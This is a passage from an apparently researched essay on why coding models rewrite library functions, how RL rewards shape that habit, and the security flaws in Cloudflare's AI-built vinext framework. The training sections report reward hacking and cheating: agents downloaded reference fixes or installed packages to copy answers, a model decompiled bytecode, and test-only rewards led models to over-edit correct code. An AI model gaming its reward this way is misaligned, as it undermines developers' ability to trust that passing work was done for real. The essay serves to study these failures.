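Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, looked at what goes wrong when models do use libraries. They checked 100 generated Python files, mostly for frameworks such as LangChain, which developers use to build applications on top of language models and which change often. In 84 of the files they found at least one faulty import, and 228 faults in all:

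| Fault | Instances | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Real component, wrong path | 93 | 81 |
| Component used but not imported | 79 | 54 |
| Component doesn't exist | 28 | 25 |
| Outdated interface | 17 | 17 |
| Import never used | 11 | 9 |

In the second row, the model was trying to use the framework, because the code refers to parts of it but lacks the line that loads them. At least the first four rows, 217 of the 228 faults, are failed attempts to use a library. An unused import could in principle mean that the model loaded a package and then did the job by hand, but Majdoub and colleagues don't record why the imports went unused.

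The 84% figure can't be applied to more stable libraries. The frameworks in this study reorganise their modules so often that a path that was correct when the model was trained may fail a year later, while most standard-library modules stay where they are. Majdoub and colleagues built a system to reduce these faults. It looks up documentation for the packages a task needs, and the model is instructed to leave out the standard library.

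### When an agent builds its own

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) directly counts home-made solutions, though for whole tools and services rather than functions. Ong and Vikati sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests that named no products, such as "add user authentication" or a question about which database to use. The requests covered 20 kinds of tool in four new projects, and Ong and Vikati reset the project after each request. A second Claude agent read each response and recorded the main choice, which it could identify in 2,073 cases.

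Claude Code built its own solution in 252 of these, or 12%. It did so in 55 of 80 cases for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on for some users) and in 52 of 109 for logging users in. These two tasks account for over 40% of the 252. It built its own solution for payments in only six of 70 cases, and those were mock-ups.

Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the custom cases by hand and judged about 80% to be genuine, which would bring the 12% down to just under 10%. The custom solutions also varied a lot in how much they reinvented. Every login system Claude Code added to the Python project counted as custom, but the typical one used passlib and python-jose for password hashing and signed tokens, so the agent wrote only the code around the cryptography. For feature flags, the alternative was often an outside service such as LaunchDarkly, and a configuration file may work well for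 a small new project.

Many of the requests also asked for a recommendation, which encourages the model to name a product. An agent that encounters the same need partway through a larger task, without being asked which tool to use, might build its own more often. The newest of the three models built its own tool in about 92 of 810 requests, compared with 77 for the oldest, but that difference could be due to chance.

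One developer's wiki-editing job is closer to what people usually mean when they complain that agents reinvent things. The developer asked Claude Opus 4.7 to fix typos on wikis hosted by Fandom, according to firef1y1203 in *Claude rewrites 3,000 lines of Python instead of importing existing libraries*, a short summary on the aggregator Feedbagel. By the end of the day, Claude had written about 3,000 lines of Python. Much of this repeated the work of pywikibot, a toolkit for automated wiki editing, and mwparserfromhell, which reads the markup that wiki pages use. Pywikibot's source code carries copyright dates from 2008 to 2026, so it was neither new nor abandoned.

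Claude's version included 122 lines of code for stripping out markup. It also included a dictionary of 18 typos, although Wikipedia's editors already share a large set of correction rules. The developer complained that Claude never searched the web for existing tools.

This is a second-hand anecdote. The summary doesn't include the agent's instructions, and we don't know whether the agent was free to install packages or would have done the same on a second attempt. People are also far more likely to post about an agent writing 3,000 unnecessary lines than about one installing the obvious package. The story shows that a recent model can do this on a task with well-known packages, but not how often it happens.

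### Looking for the rewrites themselves

In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), models often failed to call the library functions a task required, or called them incorrectly, even when given the documentation for exactly those functions. Some tasks could also be solved with equivalent stand-alone code, so a passing test doesn't prove that the model used the library. The study covers private libraries, which models know less well than Python's standard library, and a failure to call a function correctly doesn't show that the model chose to replace it.

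*Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) presents a taxonomy of inefficient code with 19 subcategories. Researchers built it by labelling 492 answers from three small open models to a set of short Python tasks. Needlessly slow algorithms appeared in 18.5% of the answers and unnecessary `else` branches in 17.5%. No subcategory covers rewriting a built-in or standard-library function, though one would expect such a taxonomy to include it.

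That data may still include rewrites of existing functions under other labels. The taxonomy's example of a slow algorithm is an insertion sort where a quicksort would be faster. In ordinary Python, the obvious fix is to call the built-in `sorted()` instead of writing either one. The labels show that the code is slow, but not whether a function for the job already existed.

Other researchers have looked for rewrites that developers later removed. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2022) describes a search for commits in which a developer deleted a method and switched all its calls to a library. *From Custom Logic to APIs* (2026) gives an example in which one library call replaced an eight-line block. Such commits are good evidence that a rewrite existed, but they include only rewrites that somebody noticed and fixed, so they can't show how often people or agents rewrite library functions.

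*Prefactory* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) used 100 of these repairs, from 61 Python projects, to test how well software can find hand-written code that a library could replace. The target libraries include NumPy and standard modules such as `collections` and `itertools`. In one case, a function looped over numbers to work out which bar of a histogram each belonged to, and a developer later replaced the loop with NumPy's `histogram()`. The old code didn't mention NumPy near the loop, so a search for the library's name would have missed it.

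Their tool, Prefactory, has a language model write small search programs for a given library. Some look for telling words, such as "bucket" or "bin", and others look for code structures, such as a loop that calculates an index and updates a list. The tool runs these programs over the whole project, ranks the matches, and has a model rewrite the ten most promising functions. It then compares the old and new versions on generated inputs and runs the project's tests.

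Prefactory found 56 of the benchmark's 100 functions, while Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, found 32 with the same underlying model. Both tools were told which library to look for, but someone surveying agents' code at large wouldn't know this. A survey using Prefactory might therefore miss nearly half of the rewrites. It might miss even more, because developers had already spotted every case in the benchmark and less obvious ones may be harder to find. Sun and colleagues counted imitations of library methods in ten Java projects years ago, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for coding agents. The difficulty of finding rewrites is probably a large part of the reason.

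### Standard-library and system functions

The most direct account of models passing over standard functions comes from the developers of Go. According to Donovan (2026) in *Using go fix to modernize Go code*, the developers noticed in December 2024 that coding assistants tended to write Go in the style of the older code they were trained on, even where the language or its library had since gained something better. The assistants often did this even when told to use the latest idioms, and in some cases their output wrongly stated that a feature did not exist.

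Splitting a line such as `Host: example.com` at the colon is a typical case:

```go
// older style
at := strings.Index(line, ":")
if at >= 0 {
	name, value = line[:at], line[at+1:]
}

// with strings.Cut, available since Go 1.18
name, value, found := strings.Cut(line, ":")
```

The older style uses the standard library to find the colon and does only the cutting by hand. Both versions need the same import, so Twist and Zhang's method couldn't distinguish between them.

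Donovan gives no figures, and newer models may have improved. Go's developers have since built dozens of checkers that find such code and suggest a replacement. Running them on pull requests from agents and people in the same projects would give at least a partial count for Go. The matches would need checking, because a library function can behave differently from the hand-written code it would replace. The developers left `slices.Clone()` out of the automatic tool for this reason, since it treats an empty list slightly differently.

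Models sometimes write their own versions of standard functions, but they also use the standard library a good deal, since a third of the Python pull requests added an import from it. No published study seems to have measured how often a model writes its own code for path handling, random numbers, date parsing, escaping or encoding when a suitable function is available, or in place of operating-system functions such as `realpath()`. The Go examples don't help much here because most are convenience functions and few protect a program from an attacker.

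The figures from RepoReuse, where agents missed between a quarter and a half of the library targets, cannot fill this gap because those targets were internal functions that an agent had to search for. Models have seen the common parts of a standard library many times in training, so they probably miss well-known functions less often. That may not hold for recent additions, if the Go developers' experience is typical. Python's `is_relative_to()`, for example, arrived only with version 3.9 in 2020, so much of the code that models learn from checks paths in some other way.

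## What in training and working conditions favours new code

Pretraining on text and code teaches a coding model to continue what people have written. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score most often comes from unit tests. A unit-test reward is a score that depends only on those tests. The habit of rewriting existing functions could start at either stage, or only once the finished agent works under a budget.

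The table lists seven candidate causes. "Measured" means somebody changed the condition and saw reuse change. "Inferred" means the condition exists and its effect follows from how training or agents work. "Conjectured" means part of the argument still has no evidence.

| Candidate cause | Functions it could affect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tests score reuse and rewriting alike | All | Inferred |
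| The model's own code passes more often | All, mainly unfamiliar ones | Conjectured |
| Training environments have no network | Packages not yet installed | Inferred |
| Practice tasks ask for self-contained functions | Mainly the standard library | Conjectured |
| Models misremember names and versions | Packages, recent library additions | Errors measured, effect on reuse inferred |
| Preference training rewards long answers | All | Conjectured |
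| Searching uses up steps and context | Mainly the repository | Link between searching and reuse partly measured, role of cost conjectured |

### Rewards that ignore reuse

Many developers train coding models with group-relative methods, of which GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the best known. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

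$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model attempts the upload-folder check from earlier eight times. Four attempts call `is_relative_to()`, four compare the paths as text, and all eight pass the tests. Every reward is 1, so the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to $\sigma_r$ to avoid dividing by zero.) This update therefore doesn't favour the library call. When some attempts fail, those that pass still get the same reward whichever method they used, so if both methods pass equally often, the updates for and against reuse cancel out on average.

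Groups like this are common. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair short Python programs and sampled six repairs of each. All six passed in 51% of groups and all six failed in another 14%, so a reward based only on tests would have provided no training signal in 65% of groups.

Some developers steer away from such groups because they waste computing time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, make eight attempts per task and use a similar method that also gives zero advantage when all rewards are equal. Their largest pool of tasks favours those that the model solves about a quarter of the time. By their formula, a task that it has just solved eight times out of eight gets a weight of

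$$\exp\left[-\frac{(1-0.25)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right] \approx 0.011$$

compared with 1 for a task solved twice out of eight. This makes sense if the aim is correctness, but it means that the model spends little time on tasks where reuse and rewriting both work and a preference between them would be easiest to teach.

Models may not follow instructions in the prompt if training doesn't reward them for doing so. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's model of that name, says its developers trained the model in stripped-down harnesses rather than full commercial ones. Full commercial harnesses contain many instructions that the task reward doesn't measure, and the developers expected the model to end up ignoring them. An instruction to look for existing functions would also go unmeasured, unless the tests happened to depend on it.

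*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 50 papers, also recommends using test results as the main reward wherever a program can run. It sorts the possible reward signals into execution, similarity to a reference, retrieval, coverage and preference. None of these directly measures how often a model reuses existing code, though rewarding similarity could encourage reuse indirectly if the reference solution calls the right functions.

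However, the largest developers don't train on tests alone. OpenAI trained codex-1, its 2025 model for the Codex agent, to match human style and preferences in pull requests as well as to pass tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the code-editor company Cursor, lists "behavioral" rewards as part of its approach. For the next version, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor inserted short hints where the model had gone wrong and trained it to act as if it had seen them. Cursor used this method for coding style, among other things.

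A grader that reads the code can also detect problems that tests miss. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), such graders flagged unnecessary edits in code that passed the tests. Cosine, which sells a coding agent, says it used reinforcement learning partly to reduce low-quality code, including duplication. Any of these rewards might favour reuse, but none of the developers gives a figure for reuse.

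Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the reward and measures reuse. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) comes closest in design. It compares five rewards, alone and combined: output format, valid syntax, static checks, similarity to a reference solution, and the share of tests passed. Counting calls to existing functions as well would have taken little extra work and shown whether the choice of reward affects reuse.

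The arithmetic in the zero-advantage argument is correct. The argument explains why a model that already rewrites existing functions could keep doing so through a lot of training, but not why it started.

### When a rewrite passes more often

A unit-test reward can also work against reuse, if reuse fails more often. Take an invented example in which a model's own code passes the tests 95% of the time, while its calls to a half-remembered library function pass 85% of the time. It tries each method four times per task. These are the five most common results, with the average advantage that each method receives:

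| Reuse attempts that pass | Rewrites that pass | How often | Average advantage of reuse | Average advantage of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 42.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 30.0% | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 9.0% | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 7.9% | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 6.3% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, seven of the eight attempts pass. Each pass has an advantage of 0.38, while the one failure, a reuse attempt, has an advantage of −2.65, which outweighs the three successful reuse attempts combined. This row occurs more than three times as often as the reverse case in the third row, so over many tasks the model learns to write its own code.

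The shift can also reinforce itself. Once the model reuses code in only one attempt out of ten, 43% of groups of eight contain no reuse ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). The model then gets less practice with the library function, so its calls are less likely to catch up with the 95%.

This can happen even if the rewrite is no better as code. The whole gap could come from the model getting an argument wrong in the library call, which a developer would fix in a minute. The same arithmetic favours reuse when the library call passes more often. For example, if the tests for the upload folder included the sibling folder `uploads_old`, the text comparison would fail and the library call would pass. Thorough tests therefore favour reuse, particularly tests of the odd cases that earlier users of the library ran into.

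It is unknown which way the gap goes in real training. In RepoReuse, the models that reused more also passed more tests, which one would not expect if calling existing functions were the riskier choice. An agent can also usually run its code before submitting it, so if it misspells a function name, it sees an error message and can correct the name without losing any reward. Calls that run but do the wrong thing without raising an error are more likely to reduce its reward.

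### What unit-test training did to debugging

Zhan and colleagues provide the best evidence that a unit-test reward can let an unwanted coding habit grow. They studied two debugging habits, changing more lines than necessary and "fixing" programs that were already correct.

Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on programs that each had a one-line bug. The reward was 1 if the repaired program passed its tests and 0 otherwise. At first, the number of edited lines rose and fell with the pass rate. After the pass rate levelled off, the average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. The researchers also tested the model every 25 steps, including on 200 bug-free programs. It left 30.8% of these unchanged at the start of training and 20.5% near the end.

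They then trained models of three sizes with the unit-test reward, and again with an extra term that credits only edits the repair needed. The data and the main settings were the same both times, so the reward was the only deliberate difference. The table shows percentages from new problems, except in the column for edited lines.

| Model | Reward | Repairs that pass | Lines edited | Edited lines that were needed | Correct programs left alone |
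|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Before training | 36.5 | 15.3 | 35.8 | 30.6 |
| 4B | Tests only | 55.1 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| 4B | Tests and edits | 55.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 48.0 |
| 9B | Before training | 41.2 | 13.7 | 43.9 | 36.6 |
| 9B | Tests only | 63.9 | 11.9 | 41.7 | 30.7 |
| 9B | Tests and edits | 62.5 | 3.0 | 67.7 | 51.6 |
| 27B | Before training | 72.9 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| 27B | Tests only | 76.3 | 7.9 | 43.2 | 26.9 |
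| 27B | Tests and edits | 79.3 | 2.6 | 79.2 | 45.8 |

At all three sizes, training on tests alone made the models more likely to change correct code and reduced the share of their edits that were necessary. Changing the reward reversed both effects with little or no drop in passing repairs. This is good causal evidence that the content of the reward affects how a model edits.

Zhan and colleagues go further and call unit-test-only rewards the root cause, which seems too strong. Before this training, all three models already edited far more than they needed to. On new problems, the 4B and 9B models edited slightly fewer lines after training on tests alone, so the growth in edits seen during training did not carry over in any simple way. On real GitHub issues, the 27B model's patches were 62% longer than the human fix before training and 47% longer after it.

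The tasks may also be partly responsible. Every program in the training set had a bug, so the model never saw a case where it should change nothing. When the researchers added correct programs and rewarded the model for leaving them unchanged, the 4B model left 73.7% of correct programs alone. The prompt in the main test also stated that the code was buggy. When the prompt allowed the models to return the code unchanged, all of them left more correct programs alone, though the 4B model trained only on tests still did so less often than the untrained one (51.4% against 68.3%).

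The experiment is relevant to reuse because it supports the general point that training on tests doesn't curb habits the tests don't measure. It also suggests that such habits can grow without direct encouragement. In the untrained models, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass, so the tests didn't obviously reward larger edits, yet the edits grew during training.

The study doesn't show whether reuse would rise or fall, because the researchers didn't count calls to existing functions and their prompt forbade the model to write a new solution from scratch. Over-editing is also a different habit from rewriting a function that already exists. For example, replacing ten lines of hand-written parsing with one library call is a large edit, so a reward for small edits would discourage that reuse.

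### Sealed training environments

An agent must install a package before using it if the project doesn't already have it. In several published training set-ups, the agent can't do this because it works in a container (an isolated copy of a small computer system) with no internet access. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training on about 280 GitHub issues with the network switched off and a reward that depended on the tests passing. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) built many of its containers by choosing a Python version based on the year of the code and installing the packages the project listed at the time.

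The usual reason for cutting internet access during training is to prevent cheating. Many training tasks come from bugs that were fixed long ago, so the answer is online. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, one agent assigned to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest ran `pip install pytest==5.4.3` to get a newer release and looked for the fix in the installed source. In response, the model's developers isolated the containers from the network, kept the third-party packages that the projects needed, and told the model not to retrieve existing solutions.

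*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) likewise blocks all outside connections except to approved services, after agents downloaded the original source code from GitHub. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents downloaded the reference fix in 1.9% of attempts before a firewall stopped the practice. That share is small, but it could grow if training rewards cheating.

In a container like this, trying to install a package wastes a step, so a model does better if it writes the code itself or uses what is already there. Training therefore probably discourages new dependencies, although no experiment compares models trained with and without network access. This would be consistent with the finding that 1.3% of agent pull requests added a dependency. Agents may face the same restriction after training. When OpenAI introduced Codex, the service loaded the project's packages into a container and disabled internet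 access before the agent started work.

Lack of network access can't explain why an agent would rewrite functions from the standard library, the installed packages or the repository itself, because these all remain available offline. It does cut the agent off from online documentation, which matters most for functions that the model knows badly.

Training models not to cheat may also favour new code, though this is more speculative and nobody seems to have tested it. Careful developers install a package and read its source to find out what it can do, but doing so is cheating when the package contains the answer. The MiMo developers added training examples in which the model recognises its own cheating and corrects it. A model that generalises too broadly from these examples may stop looking for existing code even when it should.

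### Practice tasks that ask for a new function

Older benchmarks consist mostly of small, self-contained problems. In HumanEval, the model is given a function's name and description and has to write the body. One task is to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. Python's `math.gcd()` already does this, but the benchmark's own solution uses a hand-written loop. Masud and colleagues list HumanEval and similar collections as the standard tests for turning descriptions into code. Models have had years of exposure to such problems.

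Training tasks that come without a repository give a model no reason to search for existing functions. A model trained on them could also learn to treat a request for a function as a request to write its body.

In another, newer kind of training, used for Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent remove a feature from a working codebase, then trained the model to reimplement it, with the project's tests as the reward. The model sometimes found ways around the task. In one case it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor reasonably treats both as reward hacking, since the aim was to practise building the feature.

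But when a feature is deleted, helper functions it relied on may survive elsewhere in the project, and a good solution would call them. Whether such tasks teach rewriting or reuse depends on how much useful code remains and whether using it makes the tests easier to pass, and Cursor reports neither.

Training has also moved beyond isolated functions. The four types of task in *Maco-RL* are repairing code in repositories, working in a terminal, office automation and building features across several files. If self-contained training problems were the main cause of rewriting, models trained mostly on repositories should reuse more existing code, but nobody has published that comparison.

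There is slightly better evidence that the code models see in pretraining plays a part. The Go developers complained that assistants wrote in an older style even when told to use current idioms, as we would expect if models repeat the most common pattern in their data. That tendency would more readily explain why models miss recent additions to a standard library than why they rewrite functions that have been popular for decades.

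### Misremembered functions

A model that calls a function without looking it up has to recall its name, arguments and behaviour. Models often get these details wrong for fast-changing or unfamiliar libraries, as in the faulty imports that Majdoub and colleagues found. Twist and Zhang cite earlier work in which models called deprecated functions and mentioned version numbers in only about 9% of conversations about libraries.

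Such mistakes may lead a model to rewrite existing code, depending on how it responds to the resulting error, but they don't by themselves show that it prefers its own code. Say an agent writes `from pathlib import safe_join`. `pathlib` has no such function, so Python raises an import error. The agent can list what `pathlib` contains, or it can fix the error by writing `safe_join()` itself, which often takes less effort. If it usually does the second, these mistakes lead to rewrites. They would also lower the pass rate of reuse during training, as in the example with 85%.

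Giving a model documentation helps less than one might hope. *Learning from Execution* (2026) argues that a model given a private library's documentation remains unfamiliar with the library, because it reads the pages afresh each time and keeps nothing from earlier attempts. That would fit the results of *To See is Not to Master*, which proposes training the model on made-up examples for the library.

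Agents seem to do better at specifying versions. They gave one for 75% of the dependencies they added to pull requests, and Twist and Zhang think this is because agents can see the project's list of dependencies. The comparison with the 9% is loose, since people may discuss a library without needing a version number, but copying a version from a list in the repository is easier than recalling one.

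The errors are well documented, but it is an inference, though a plausible one, that agents respond to a failed call by writing their own code. Researchers could settle this fairly easily by checking session logs for what agents do after an import error. Failed calls are probably a weak cause of rewriting for common standard-library functions, because models have seen those functions so often.

### A taste for long answers

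After pretraining, developers often train models on preferences. People, or another model, choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If the judges tend to pick answers that look complete, the coding model could learn to write 40 lines with their own parsing and error handling instead of three lines that call a library.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews research on the quality of generated code and discusses two ways training might make that code longer. The first is preference training, where one study found that the gains in reward came largely from longer responses. The second is a flaw in GRPO. The original method averages its update over the length of each attempt, so each word in a long failed attempt receives a smaller penalty than each word in a short one. This makes failed answers longer.

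Both findings concern the length of a response, which can include pages of reasoning that are not in the submitted file. As Kadam points out, neither study looked at code quality, and nobody seems to have measured whether long reasoning leads to long code. Kadam also cites the SlopCodeBench result that agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source Python projects. But agents' code may be verbose because they rewrite functions for any of the other reasons here, so this result doesn't show that preference training is the cause.

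Human preferences can also discourage new code. An experienced reviewer may well prefer the three lines, and training codex-1 towards human pull-request preferences could have taught it the same preference. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 earned rewards for brevity and elegance as well as success. Of the seven causes, this one has the least evidence.

### The price of looking

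An agent can write a new twenty-line function in one step, but finding an existing one in a large repository takes several. The agent has to guess a search term, open the likely files, read the function and check that it does the right thing.

Cursor charges $0.50 per million tokens (word fragments) that its Composer 2.5 model reads and $2.50 per million that it writes. If a line of code averages ten tokens, reading 500 lines costs $0.0025, five times the $0.0005 it costs to write a 20-line function. The 500 lines also stay in the agent's context, the text it processes again at every later step, so they could add about $0.10 over 40 more steps at full price.

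Even that is small beside the $5 per turn that Ma and colleagues allowed in mini-SWE-agent. They also limited the agent to 120 commands and 40 minutes. The models were not reluctant to search. Without a count of the commands they had used, they tended to use their whole budget exploring and submit nothing, so Ma and colleagues had to add that count to the harness.

The reminder might have made them stop too early, and Ma and colleagues don't report reuse without it. But OpenCode had no limit on steps or cost, only the same 40-minute time limit, and its reuse was about the same. Limits on commands and money therefore probably didn't hold reuse back in this benchmark. They could matter more in a commercial product that charges for every token, or in a repository with millions of lines.

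How much an agent searches seems to affect how much existing code it reuses. When Qwen3.7-plus received a list of its own earlier functions, it opened about half as many files and called fewer library functions. Of the seven possible causes, this one comes closest to having been measured, although the researchers changed what the agent knew and not how much effort searching took.

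## How rewritten code introduces security flaws

A rewritten function usually handles ordinary input well, because that is what the tests cover. Security flaws come from input that nobody thought to test. In the upload-folder example, that input was a sibling folder with a similar name. Larger pieces of code have many more such flaws. In February 2026, a whole web framework was rewritten, and outsiders found dozens of them within days.

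The framework was Next.js, and the rewrite came from Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and protects them from attacks. A Cloudflare engineer asked for it, so the case shows what can go wrong when a model reimplements mature code, not how often agents do so unasked. The rewrite is also far bigger than a typical rewritten function, and some of its flaws arose only when several components went wrong together.

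### Next.js in a week

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites with React, a library for user interfaces. The hosting company Vercel develops it, and Cloudflare found it hard to run on its own servers. An older project, OpenNext, adapts the files that Next.js produces for other hosts, but changes between versions of Next.js kept causing problems. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes how he instead had Anthropic's Claude reproduce the interface of Next.js in a new framework, vinext, so that existing sites could keep their code.

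Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, then gave it one task at a time. Claude wrote both the code and the tests. If the tests passed, the code was merged, and if they failed, Claude received the error messages and tried again. Other agents reviewed the pull requests and addressed the comments. The work took less than a week and over 800 sessions, cost about $1,100 in tokens, and covered 94% of the Next.js 16 interface.

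The project had over 1,700 tests of the code and another 380 that ran pages in a browser, including some from Next.js. It also reused a good deal of existing software, relying on the widely used build tool Vite for compiling and bundling. Faulkner called vinext experimental and advised caution, though a beta version of the US government site CIO.gov already ran on it.

Vercel's chief executive, who posts as rauchg, soon announced that his company had found seven vulnerabilities: two critical, two high, two medium and one low. His post doesn't describe them. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports that the security company's automated scanner produced 45 findings overnight. After discarding false positives and minor issues, a researcher confirmed 24 by hand. The scanner had rated four of those critical and seven high.

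These numbers can't be added together, because Vercel had reported some of the same flaws, and many of the 24 share a root cause. Hacktron also warns that its model often gets the severity wrong. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and Hacktron sells security scans, so both had reasons to publicise the flaws. But Hacktron published the faulty code alongside its explanations, and Cloudflare fixed the problems.

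### Defaults that went missing

Web servers often store data they have fetched in a cache so they can answer later requests faster. The server uses a cache key to decide which requests can share a stored copy. In vinext, the key consisted of the web address, the type of request and the request's body. It left out the headers, which carry a user's login token or cookie. When two users ask for their own profiles, their requests often differ only in the headers, so vinext could send the first user's profile to everyone who asked after that.

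Hacktron reports that Next.js prevents this with a rule that doesn't appear in the API documentation. If a request carries a login token or cookie, Next.js automatically keeps it out of the shared cache. The Next.js tests didn't cover the rule either, so Claude could match both the documentation and the tests without reproducing it.

PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches code review, uses this flaw to argue that mature software is full of "scars," the odd branches and strict defaults that developers added after something went wrong. It argues that someone who rebuilds the features from the outside won't notice them. Hacktron also attributes the caching rule to production incidents but doesn't identify any, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

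The rule was available to Claude, though, because Next.js is open source, and Faulkner saw Claude go into its internals to track down bugs. An agent that compared the two caching functions line by line might well have found the missing condition. Faulkner's process gave it no reason to make that comparison once the tests passed, a weakness shared by unit-test rewards in training.

Good documentation doesn't always prevent these flaws. Many Next.js sites check logins in middleware, code that runs before the server answers a request. By default, Next.js runs middleware on every route. The first version of vinext, a rewrite of Next.js, didn't run it on API routes, which return data instead of pages. A site that relied on the documented default would have lost its login check on those routes after moving to vinext, without any error message.

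### Two readings of one address

Web addresses can contain encoded characters, which the server has to decode. Next.js decodes each address once and passes the result to every later stage. vinext had five entry points and decoded some addresses twice, once before the middleware ran and once after. The middleware could therefore receive a half-decoded address, fail to match it to a protected page and skip the login check. The router then finished the decoding and served the page.

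Hacktron points out that the code was correct at each layer. The flaw arose because two layers interpreted the address differently, which security researchers call a parser differential. Five of the seven flaws Hacktron lists as high severity involve how part of vinext read or matched an address.

A much smaller rewrite can cause the same problem. Suppose a project's router uses one function to interpret addresses, and an agent adding a login check writes its own. Even if the new function is more careful, an attacker could get past the check with an address that the two functions interpret differently. Reusing the existing function, whatever its quality, ensures that the router and the login check interpret addresses the same way.

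Parsers also show how much edge cases matter. PentesterLab describes `url-parse`, a JavaScript package that offered a lightweight alternative to existing address parsers and reached millions of downloads a week. It received six vulnerability reports in under two years. Backslashes, missing port numbers and encoded characters could each make it misread an address, which could let an attacker redirect users or reach internal services. According to PentesterLab, older parsers already handled these cases because people had attacked them in the same ways.

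People wrote `url-parse`, so this mechanism isn't specific to language models. Anyone who installed it was reusing a widely used package, but still got the kind of flaws that rewriting code introduces.

### What the tests left out

Tests that Cloudflare had taken from Next.js failed to catch another serious flaw in vinext. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) explains that version 16 of Next.js lets developers put a login check in a function called `proxy`. In one of vinext's two routing systems, the check worked during development, but the production version looked only for the function's older names and silently ignored `proxy`. A developer could therefore test the login check successfully and then publish a site where it didn't run.

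Next.js has tests for what happens when the expected function is missing. Cloudflare hadn't copied them because it had selected tests by feature and counted middleware as covered. After the discovery, the project needed to go through more than 365 directories of Next.js tests, file by file, to find what else it had left out. The most useful tests for security are often those that developers wrote after a particular failure, and selecting by feature can easily miss them.

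Sanglé-Ferrière, whose company sells automated code review, adds that the new name came out after most models' training data ended. A model that relies on its training data would therefore make this mistake, much as coding assistants did with newer Go functions. But this agent could look things up in the Next.js source, so Sanglé-Ferrière goes too far in saying that the model "literally couldn't have known about it".

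The flaw Hacktron considers the worst had a different cause. When several requests arrived at once, one user's request could read another user's login data. Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript on servers, has a standard tool for keeping each request's data separate. The tool has one method that isolates each request and a simpler one, which Claude used, that doesn't guarantee isolation. The simpler method wasn't available on Cloudflare's servers, so vinext fell back on a single variable that every request shared.

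All the tests passed because they sent only one request at a time. The flaw came from calling the wrong function, not from rewriting one. A suitable standard function existed, but Claude called the one next to it, much as pip's developers did with `commonprefix()`. The total of 24 flaws in vinext therefore includes some from misusing existing code as well as some from rewriting it.

### More code within an attacker's reach

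The attack surface of a program is all the code an attacker's input can reach. Calling a function that the program already uses adds very little to the attack surface, while rewriting it adds a whole new function. In vinext, for example, the new code for resizing images ran before the middleware. If it couldn't convert a file, it returned the original, even when the login check should have blocked access. It could also send visitors to an attacker's site. Neither flaw affected how images looked on the page, so ordinary use wouldn't have revealed them.

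Still, a rewrite can reduce the attack surface if it does less than the original. In May 2026, the React team and Vercel disclosed a new batch of flaws in React and Next.js. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 12 advisories, half of them high severity. Three describe ways around middleware, and three describe cache poisoning, where an attacker gets a harmful response stored for other users. These are broadly the same types of flaw as in vinext, even though people had been attacking Next.js for years.

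According to Cloudflare, none of the Next.js flaws affected the latest release of vinext. It had never implemented some of the vulnerable features, and it removed certain internal headers from incoming requests. This is good evidence against the idea that older code is always safer. It doesn't show that vinext was safer overall, because a search for flaws in Next.js would miss most flaws that exist only in vinext. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in its own framework.

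Components can also interpret the same input differently when the original code is kept. OpenNext adapts Next.js instead of replacing it, but adds its own cache. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Opennextjs/Cloudflare package* lists a flaw in which this cache and the middleware interpreted encoded addresses differently, so the cache could return a protected page without a login check. The option that caused the flaw is off by default. Any new layer that reads attackers' input can introduce this kind of flaw, even when the code beneath it is well tested.

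The developers of vinext later changed how they work. In their instructions to contributors, they admit that they had "repeatedly shipped fixes that diverged from Next.js" because nobody had searched the Next.js tests first. *Confession Density Isn't Bug Density*, by MarisollieNULL, quotes this and describes a May 2026 audit that tried six types of attack on four test sites and found nothing. By then, the code referred to specific past advisories and to copied Next.js tests. A pseudonymous researcher's 30 or so requests can't establish that vinext is secure, but they suggest that a rewrite can recover some of the lost protections if its developers look for them. That work took much longer than the rewrite itself. The first beta appeared about 20 weeks after the announcement, according to ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*.

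### Cloudflare's OAuth library

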